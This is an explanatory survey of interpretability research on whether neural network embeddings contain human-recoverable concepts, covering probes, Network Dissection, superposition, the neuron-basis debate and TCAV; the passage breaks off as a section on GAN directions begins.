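# Whether the internal embeddings of neural networks contain concepts that people can recover

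## What it means for an embedding to contain a concept

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. It processes an input, such as a photograph, in a series of steps called layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new lists of numbers called embeddings. A typical embedding of a photograph holds a few hundred unlabelled numbers. Researchers want to know whether these numbers follow factors that people recognise, such as colour, shape, object parts or depth, and how to extract those factors if they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of networks, that the question matters in practice because people design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns from it.

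### From an image to embeddings

An image is already a list of numbers before a network processes it. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which starts by cutting the picture into square patches. A picture of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches of side P, so this one yields 196 patches when P is 16 pixels. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (also 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest version), then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the picture. The result is the patch's first embedding.

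ViT-Base then applies twelve layers, each with two steps. The first, attention, lets information flow between patches: every vector receives a weighted mixture computed from all the others. The second step runs each vector separately through a small network. Leaving out a rescaling operation, the arithmetic for the vectors z is

z′ = z + attention(z), and then z_new = z′ + MLP(z′),

where MLP stands for the small network. Both steps add to the vector already there, so each patch keeps one vector of constant length from bottom to top. That vector, at whatever layer someone inspects it, is a patch token. A patch of brown fur starts out as little more than its own pixels and can end up carrying information about the animal around it.

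One additional vector, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues call the class token, passes through the layers without representing a particular patch. Its final value serves as the embedding of the whole image and has 768 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the pixels. DINOv3, an image encoder that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues trained without human labels (*DINOv3*, 2025), also outputs a class token, along with patch tokens and some spare vectors called register tokens. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) describes the usual practice of keeping only the patch tokens when location matters. For tasks such as estimating depth, engineers commonly take embeddings from layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 instead of just the last layer, a practice that *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) questions.

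Convolutional networks, the older design, slide small filters across the image instead. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel, and the responses of all channels at one grid position form the embedding of that part of the image.

These embeddings differ from the input code of an image generator, although people often use the term "latent space" for both. Many generators start with a list of random numbers, drawn from a distribution that the designer picked, and turn it into a picture. Changing one number changes the picture, so its effect is visible. An encoder starts with an image and produces the embedding partway through its computation. Nobody picks the embedding's distribution, and the encoder doesn't output a picture that would show the effect of changing a number.

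Turning an embedding back into a picture takes a separate procedure. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) used a small DINOv3 model that reduces an image to 384 numbers, and adjusted a generated image until its embedding pointed in the same direction as that of an alpine photograph. The results had mountains, snow and a lake, but some objects were misplaced or duplicated. Jensen attributes much of this error to the generating procedure. All pictures made this way mix what the embedding contains with what the procedure adds.

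### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations, or one channel in a convolutional network. A factor is a property that varies across the data, such as pose or lighting, whether or not anyone has named it. A concept is a pattern that someone recovers from embeddings and proposes, perhaps wrongly, as representing a factor, object, part or texture. Barez and colleagues define a concept more loosely, as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts and may have no human name.

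A layer with two neurons is enough to show why the choice of coordinates matters. Suppose it receives four kinds of image and produces these embeddings:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Along (1,1) | Along (1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red square | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Blue circle | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Blue square | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A direction in embedding space can represent a concept that neither neuron represents alone. Neuron 1 gives 0 for both a red square and a blue circle, so it represents neither red nor circle, and neuron 2 has the same problem. A direction is a vector, usually a weighted mix of many neurons. We read an embedding along a direction by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. Along (1,1), every red image gives 2 and every blue one gives −2, whatever its shape. Along (1,−1), the circles give 2 and the squares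 give −2. The embeddings therefore contain both colour and shape, along axes turned 45 degrees from those of the neurons.

Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Then every embedding in the example equals c(1,1) + s(1,−1). This is a simple case of the linear representation hypothesis, in which concepts are directions and an embedding is a weighted sum of them. For real networks, Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

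The two vectors in the formula make up a dictionary, the set of vectors from which a method rebuilds embeddings. A different dictionary, made up of (1,0), (0,1), (0,−1) and (−1,0), rebuilds the table just as exactly if each image uses one entry with a weight of 2. Its entries stand for "red circle", "red square" and so on, and none of them stands for colour. Perfect reconstruction is therefore not enough to determine which dictionary is right, and whether the data alone could ever be enough has to be settled by mathematical proof.

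Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and many of those neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. A neuron in a language model might respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew. The most common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. It would do this by representing features as overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons does not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are no more features than neurons. The table above also has two factors and two neurons, and neither neuron tracks either factor.

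Jensen extracted about 12,000 directions from DINOv3's 384-number embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few entries in a large dictionary. The person who trains a sparse autoencoder normally chooses the dictionary's size beforehand, so the 12,000 figure doesn't measure how many concepts DINOv3 has.

### Three meanings of "encodes"

Researchers often write that a layer "encodes" colour. They may mean that a probe can read colour from it. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on embeddings with known labels and tested on new ones. They may mean that colour organises the space, so that images of similar colour lie close together, or changing the colour moves an embedding the same way wherever it starts. In the table, going from red to blue adds (−2,−2) for both circles and squares. Or they may mean that the network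 uses colour, in that its later computation and output depend on it.

Even with two neurons, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the next layer computes only neuron 1 minus neuron 2. This difference depends only on shape, because moving an embedding along (1,1), the colour direction, raises both neurons by the same amount. The network then doesn't use colour, even though colour is still perfectly readable and still organises the space. A factor can also be readable without having a direction. No straight line separates red circles and blue squares from blue circles and red squares, but a nonlinear probe that compares the absolute values of the two coordinates classifies every case correctly.

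There is decent evidence that real image networks organise their embeddings, some of it obtained without labels. Siméoni and colleagues took the patch tokens of an aerial photograph, found the three directions along which they varied most, and displayed these as red, green and blue. Roads, houses and greenery came out in different colours. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) collected embeddings from 1,697 pretrained vision models on eight standard image collections, and reports clusters of related images, with finer groups nested inside broader ones. In the model it examines most closely, flowers from two separate collections share a region, and one axis of a reduced map separates cats and their relatives from dogs and bears. Such maps reduce about 2,000 dimensions to a handful, which can make clusters look tighter than they are. They also don't show whether anything downstream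 depends on a region such as the one for flowers.

### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe establishes the first claim, readability, and even that requires controls. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) point out that no layer can add information about an image that its pixels lacked. If a photograph shows a lion, the pixels already contain that information. The layers change its form, and a linear probe measures how well a weighted sum can pick it out in that form.

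In one experiment, probes were trained after successive blocks of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. Their error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. Some of that drop may have occurred because the probes used channel averages, and the number of channels grew from 256 to 2,048, giving later probes more inputs. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, which suggests that depth itself made the classes easier for probes to identify.

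A factor can be readable from an embedding even if the network didn't learn it. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A researcher who skipped this comparison could wrongly conclude that training produced this structure.

The probe may also do the learning itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model, with probes for parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed in all contexts, so that a probe could do well only by memorising each word's tag. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real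 tags but only 71.2% on the random ones. This is a good argument for linear probes, though the linear probe still memorised many of the random tags.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't test the third claim, that the network uses the concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that researchers train the network once, freeze it, and then train the probe on a different task, so the probe's score doesn't depend on what the network does next. In the two-neuron example, a colour probe scores 100% whether the next layer adds the neurons or subtracts them. Belinkov also describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help the network with its task. Probes could still read the property afterwards.

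To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the embedding and observe the effect on the output. Elazar and colleagues (2021), whose work Belinkov reviews, removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's embeddings. They found that a high probe score for a property did not reliably predict a large loss of performance when that property was removed. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) found that adjusting embeddings with the help of a probe for singular and plural improved a model's handling of verb agreement. Some probes therefore find information that the network uses, but a probe's accuracy alone does not show whether it is one of them. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the probe may simply have been too simple to detect the property. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses that later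 interventions can test.

### Early history

The idea that tables of numbers contain useful hidden factors is older than modern neural networks. In 1990 Scott Deerwester, Susan Dumais and colleagues published latent semantic analysis, a method for searching documents. It starts from a table that counts how often each word occurs in each document, then uses the singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, to approximate the table with far fewer dimensions. Words that occur in similar documents end up close together, so a search for "car" can find a text that mentions only "automobile". Its inventors wanted better search and did not try to interpret the individual dimensions. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues drew attention to a stronger kind of structure in word vectors learned by neural networks. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and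 add the vector for "woman", the nearest word other than those three is often "queen". The difference between two vectors seemed to represent a relation that also applied to other words, which made directions a natural place to look for concepts.

Early evidence from image networks came from individual neurons. Quoc Le had reported neurons selective for objects in a network trained without labels. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) then examined a network trained to tell apart 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without object labels. Paid workers looked at the 60 images that most strongly activated each neuron, with the responsible regions marked, and named the common theme. Early layers had more neurons for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects. In one late layer of 256 neurons, 15 detected buildings,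 9 people and 6 lamps. The objects detected in this layer tended to be those most useful for telling scenes apart (a correlation of 0.84). The correlation with how often objects appeared in the images was weaker (0.54). But 115 of the 256 neurons detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also used textures or parts to recognise scenes.

### Six views and three tests

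Researchers have since developed six views of what a network's embeddings contain. The simplest is that single neurons stand for concepts, so people can label a layer one neuron at a time. Others hold that a concept is a direction, which they find by comparing examples labelled as having a property with examples that lack it. A third group treats a layer as a sum of a few visual parts. They recover these parts by matrix factorisation, which writes a table of embeddings as a table of weights times a shorter table of shared vectors. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume instead that a layer holds thousands of concepts and that any one image activates only a few. Others object on geometric grounds to treating concepts as directions at all, and hold that they are regions of the space. Sceptics argue that the concepts come from the method rather than the network, because methods with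 different assumptions extract different factors from the same embeddings.

Three tests help to decide between them. The first is whether the same concepts appear again when someone retrains the network or studies a different one. The second is whether people recognise the concepts, either from examples or by checking them against labels made beforehand. The third is whether the network uses the concepts, so that removing or strengthening one changes the output as predicted.

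## The view that single neurons stand for concepts

If single neurons stand for concepts, researchers can interpret a layer by recording what each of its neurons responds to. Zhou and colleagues did this for their scene network, but had to pay people to look at images for every neuron. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with a score that a computer can calculate for any convolutional network. They also tested whether neurons are special compared with other directions in the same space, as this approach assumes.

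### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

The method starts with images in which people have labelled the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five labelled collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 kinds of scene, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for scenes and textures cover the whole image.

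The next step is to find where each neuron is strongly active. In a convolutional layer, each neuron produces a grid of responses for every image. The method sets a threshold T for each neuron so that only 0.5% of its responses, over all positions in all images, exceed it. It then enlarges each grid to the size of its image and keeps every pixel where the response is at least T. These pixels form the neuron's mask, M.

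The last step compares M with L, the pixels that people labelled with a given concept. The score is called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M, in L or in both).

Both counts cover the whole collection except images with no labels in the concept's category. A neuron counts as a detector if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed that threshold, the neuron is assigned the one with the highest score. A layer's result is the number of different concepts its neurons detect, so ten dog detectors add only one to the total.

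A cut-off of 0.04 is permissive. Suppose a concept covers 1% of all pixels and a neuron's mask covers 0.5%. By chance they would share 0.005% of pixels, for a score of about 0.003. To score 0.04, they have to share about 0.058%. The concept then accounts for about 12% of the neuron's mask, far more than the 1% expected by chance, but the other 88% lies on something else. A "lamp detector" may therefore respond to many things besides lamps. Other cut-offs change the number of detectors, but Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks stays the same.

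They checked the labels on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Raters saw 15 images with a neuron's most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, the raters agreed with existing human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 neurons. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those 194. A second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions, so the automatic labels were decent but clearly worse. In the first layer, raters accepted automatic labels for only 37% of the 57 interpretable neurons. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect, and a neuron gets a low score if Broden has no label for its pattern, however obvious that pattern is to a person. Even a label that matches well can differ from a person's description.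 The method labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

The first two layers mostly detected colours and textures, while the fifth had more detectors for objects and parts. Training on scenes also produced more detectors for high-level concepts than training the same architecture to classify objects. This fits earlier results from Zhou and colleagues.

### The rotation test

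Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of neurons is as easy to interpret as a single neuron. If that were true, there would be little reason to label single neurons in particular, because almost any mixture would seem to have a meaning.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They multiplied the neurons' responses to an image, f(x), by a random rotation matrix Q, so each coordinate of Qf(x) was a weighted mix of all 256 neurons. A rotation loses no information, because Qᵀ undoes it. If the rest of the network computes g(f(x)), a modified network can apply Qᵀ and then g to the rotated responses and give exactly the same output. A linear probe would also do equally well before and after the rotation. But the method detected 80% fewer distinct concepts after the rotation. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger ones reduced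 it more.

This result is strong evidence that the neurons' own axes matter in this layer. A plausible reason is that AlexNet sets negative responses to zero separately for each neuron, which gives neurons a different role in training from other directions. The experiment also shows that readability and interpretability differ, since the rotated layer contains the same information but far fewer of its coordinates match a concept that people have named.

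The test compared neurons only with random axes, so it doesn't show that neurons are the best ones. In the two-neuron example with red and blue shapes, the axes for colour and shape were turned 45 degrees from the neurons. With 256 neurons, a random rotation has practically no chance of landing on one particular set of meaningful axes, so the test would almost certainly have missed them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the study, is right to conclude only that neurons are more interpretable than one would expect of a set of axes for the space.

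Neurons can be much better than random axes for explaining a network and still be worse than well-chosen axes. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components in a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Principal components are perpendicular directions chosen so that the embeddings vary as much as possible along the first, then the second, and so on. Like the random axes, they are a rotation of the neurons, but one fitted to the data. Explanations based on neurons reflected the network's function less completely than those based on principal components, and were harder for people to understand.

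### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The most influential evidence against the view came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied in detail. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Then, in 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a puzzling circuit (a group of neurons and the weights that connect them). A neuron in one layer detected cars, and in the next layer the car signal seemed to spread across a set of neurons that detected dogs.

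Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues published the circuit in 2020 as a case of superposition. In their interpretation, the network had run out of neurons, so it stored "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons that later neurons could recover. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, explains why this was so discouraging. If a network combines unrelated things simply because they don't interfere, it could have combined them in many other ways that work almost as well. Researchers would then learn almost nothing from what a neuron responds to, and would have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts before they could study the network at all.

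Studies of language models in 2023 also found few interpretable neurons. Cammarata recalls an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) reported that a sparse autoencoder applied to an image model recovered curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed.

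The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, such as when the network represents features nonlinearly. But researchers often treated a polysemantic neuron as a sign of superposition, and the standard examples came from InceptionV1.

### Cammarata's case that the examples were misread

Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, argues that both examples have more ordinary explanations. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, though its title is much bolder. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars is that both contain a V shape. The neuron would then detect a single feature that people had described as two objects.

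That explanation is plausible, but a common element is easy to find after the fact, since almost any two objects share some shape or texture. The explanation could be tested. If it is right, V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car should activate the neuron, and cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V should not.

In the car-to-dog circuit, storing a car across dog neurons would be useful only if later neurons used that combination, and Cammarata now reports that none do. He attributes the spread of the car signal to ordinary generalisation and composition. He also says that this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another. If he is right that no later neurons use the combination, the field has lost its best worked example of superposition in an image network. Other networks could still use superposition, and the failure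 to find a second circuit is weak evidence against that when few people have traced circuits in this much detail.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. In the improved network, he reports that 99 to 100% are "easily interpretable". This figure can't be compared with the detector counts from Network Dissection, because it depends on whether a person can make sense of a neuron, while Network Dissection required an overlap of 0.04 with labels made beforehand. Readers can browse the network's neurons for themselves, although they may find patterns more easily after reading that the neurons are clear.

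The experiment with model size is better evidence, because the two hypotheses predict different results. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, but found that the small ones had coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. The neurons remained mostly understandable at every size. If others confirm this, small size alone doesn't make this kind of network mix unrelated concepts.

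Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new responses during training as a tree branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron had combined them at random. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the hardest neurons to interpret that he could find, he saw them acquire related responses in the same way.

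This proposal makes the view easier to defend but also changes it. In the strict version, everything that activates a neuron has something in common. With recursive generalisation, each response only needs to be related to an earlier one, and a long enough chain could connect almost anything. A chain that a researcher constructs from the finished neuron could be a coincidence, so it is important to check it against the history of training. If the neuron detected "diy" before it detected "do it yourself", the chain did occur in the network.

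Cammarata extends the argument to language models with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately and calls them poles. By his estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on whether to include weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. The audit can also label related activity as unrelated. Its tool gave a neuron for the Titanic some "unrelated jobs" because it looked only at the text before each activation and missed that the word "boat" often came next.

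### Testing neurons in a large language model

Two studies from November 2026 tested neurons in language models more systematically. Both concern neurons in the middle of the MLP, the small network that processes each token's vector separately. (A token is a word or part of a word, and its vector plays the same role as a patch token in an image network.) In many current language models, neuron i computes its activation from the token's vector x as

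aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x),

where gᵢ and uᵢ are learned vectors. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The MLP then adds the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all its neurons to the token's vector. Each neuron thus has its own fixed output vector wᵢ, and only the amount it adds depends on the input. Because aᵢ can be negative, a neuron can push the token's vector in either of two opposite directions, which is why Cammarata counts poles.

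*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be hopeless as units of study. Cammarata is a co-author, and the paper is a companion to his essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that neurons do not matter only in large groups, through small contributions from thousands of them at once.

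A neuron's strong activations might also have no common purpose. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that neurons have few enough modes to describe.

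Finally, descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. AI research agents wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because "something about Colorado" would be enough to pick a passage about Denver out of random text. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that the second model had predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The descriptions also allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard with descriptions that only summarised a few examples, so it is good evidence that they capture something general.

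These percentages all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the four families of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so larger models needed more neurons for each token.

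| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The low share in Goodfire's model also depends partly on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, but they left intact a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, which is still sparse, but less so than 7.8%.

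Neurons in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model look very selective, but they only receive tokens that the router has already sorted. In two such models other than Goodfire's, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

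### Judging neurons by what they add

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output when it is active. Most earlier work had focused on what makes a neuron active. Shone and Dunlap tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

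A neuron can be polysemantic when judged by its inputs even though its output has a single clear meaning. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an automated description of its inputs doesn't mention this connection.

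To read such outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which translates a vector in the middle of a model into words. It estimates how small changes to a token's vector at one layer affect what comes later, then averages these effects over many positions in text to produce one linear map for each layer. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This figure is a share of occasions, so it doesn't rule out neurons that add different concepts on different occasions.

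Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy estimates from some text positions corrupt the average used by the J-lens, and they propose a corrected version. This noise could make a clear neuron look confusing or put a misleading word on an unclear one, so the 1% figure depends partly on the lens.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, although researchers had abandoned neurons partly because they thought the meaning of a vector changes from layer to layer. Another reason was that facts seemed to be spread over too many neurons to follow. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually take changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed and still be readable from its parts.

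*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as practical tools. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, even though the neurons needed no separate training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders.

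### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew much enthusiasm and some blunt criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the larger picture.

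The November studies, published after these comments, partly address the criticism that the essay is only a hunch. They do not address Hilton's objection, because Hilton's 0.01% estimates how much of a model's working anyone can explain, while Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that have one main function. Both figures could be roughly right. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, and labeling them all correctly would not explain how they combine to produce the next word. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

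Cammarata's claim that architectural changes made almost an entire layer legible conflicts more directly with human experiments on image networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people understand individual neurons. Participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly and images that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. Neurons in larger models were no easier to understand than those in smaller ones, and larger training sets, different architectures and different training methods did not help either.

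The two results might be compatible. The human experiments compared existing networks, which differ in many ways at once, while Cammarata changed one architecture and kept its size and data fixed. The participants also saw only a few example images. They could not watch a neuron develop during training or trace its connections, and a neuron whose responses spread by recursive generalisation would probably confuse them. Giving participants the same task with neurons from the original and the improved InceptionV1 would help settle the question. If the improved neurons are easy to interpret, people who know nothing about the debate should score higher on them.

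The neurons in the language-model studies sit inside the MLPs, as do their counterparts in vision transformers. They add their output vectors to the vectors that pass from layer to layer, but they are not coordinates of those vectors. ViT-Base has 3,072 such neurons in each of its twelve layers, so 36,864 output vectors contribute to patch tokens of only 768 numbers. Every neuron could therefore have a clear meaning even if no coordinate of the patch token did. Someone who starts from the patch token would still have to look for the concept as a direction.

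## The view that concepts are directions found with labelled examples

The easiest way to find a direction for a concept is to collect images that show it and images that don't, then look for the direction that best separates their embeddings. A linear probe does this, but good separation shows only that the concept can be read from the embeddings. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of whether the network's output responds to the concept. Other researchers moved along such directions in image generators, where anyone can check the effect by looking at the resulting picture.

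### Testing with concept activation vectors

Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras. They collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos, run both through the network up to a chosen layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector v that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the striped side.

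The next step is to calculate how the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly along v. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for photo x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for "zebra". The sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each neuron. Kim and colleagues calculate this for every zebra photo and count the positive cases:

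TCAV score = (zebra photos with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photos).

TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". A TCAV score of 1 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for every zebra photo.

The two-neuron example with red and blue shapes shows what TCAV adds to a probe. Suppose the network's score for "circle" is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, so its gradient is (1,−1) for every image. The CAV for circles also points along (1,−1), so every sensitivity is positive and the TCAV score is 1. The CAV for red points along (1,1), so the score's sensitivity to red is exactly 0, even though a probe reads colour perfectly.

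With real data, the vector for red would tilt a little towards circles in one fit and a little away from them in the next, so its score would jump between 1 and 0. Even a random collection of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit each concept's vector, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, this check removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

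The concepts that passed were often sensible, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Some revealed biases, such as an association between the concept "female" and the class "apron". The method also needs few examples. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested did.

Agreement with common sense is weak evidence, because a network could recognise zebras by something other than stripes. Kim and colleagues therefore tested TCAV in an experiment where they could check its results. They wrote captions into photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photos without captions, since a network that had relied on captions should do badly there. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly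 on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were higher. Fifty people also tried to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

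A more practical example is a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For mild disease, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The network often graded mild cases too high, and the score pointed to a plausible cause.

A concept can have a high TCAV score but only a small effect, because the score counts whether each sensitivity is positive and ignores its size. The concept's vector may also include more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits.

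### Directions that edit generated pictures

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a kind of image generator that turns a code of random numbers into a realistic picture, so people can see how the picture changes when the code is moved along a direction.

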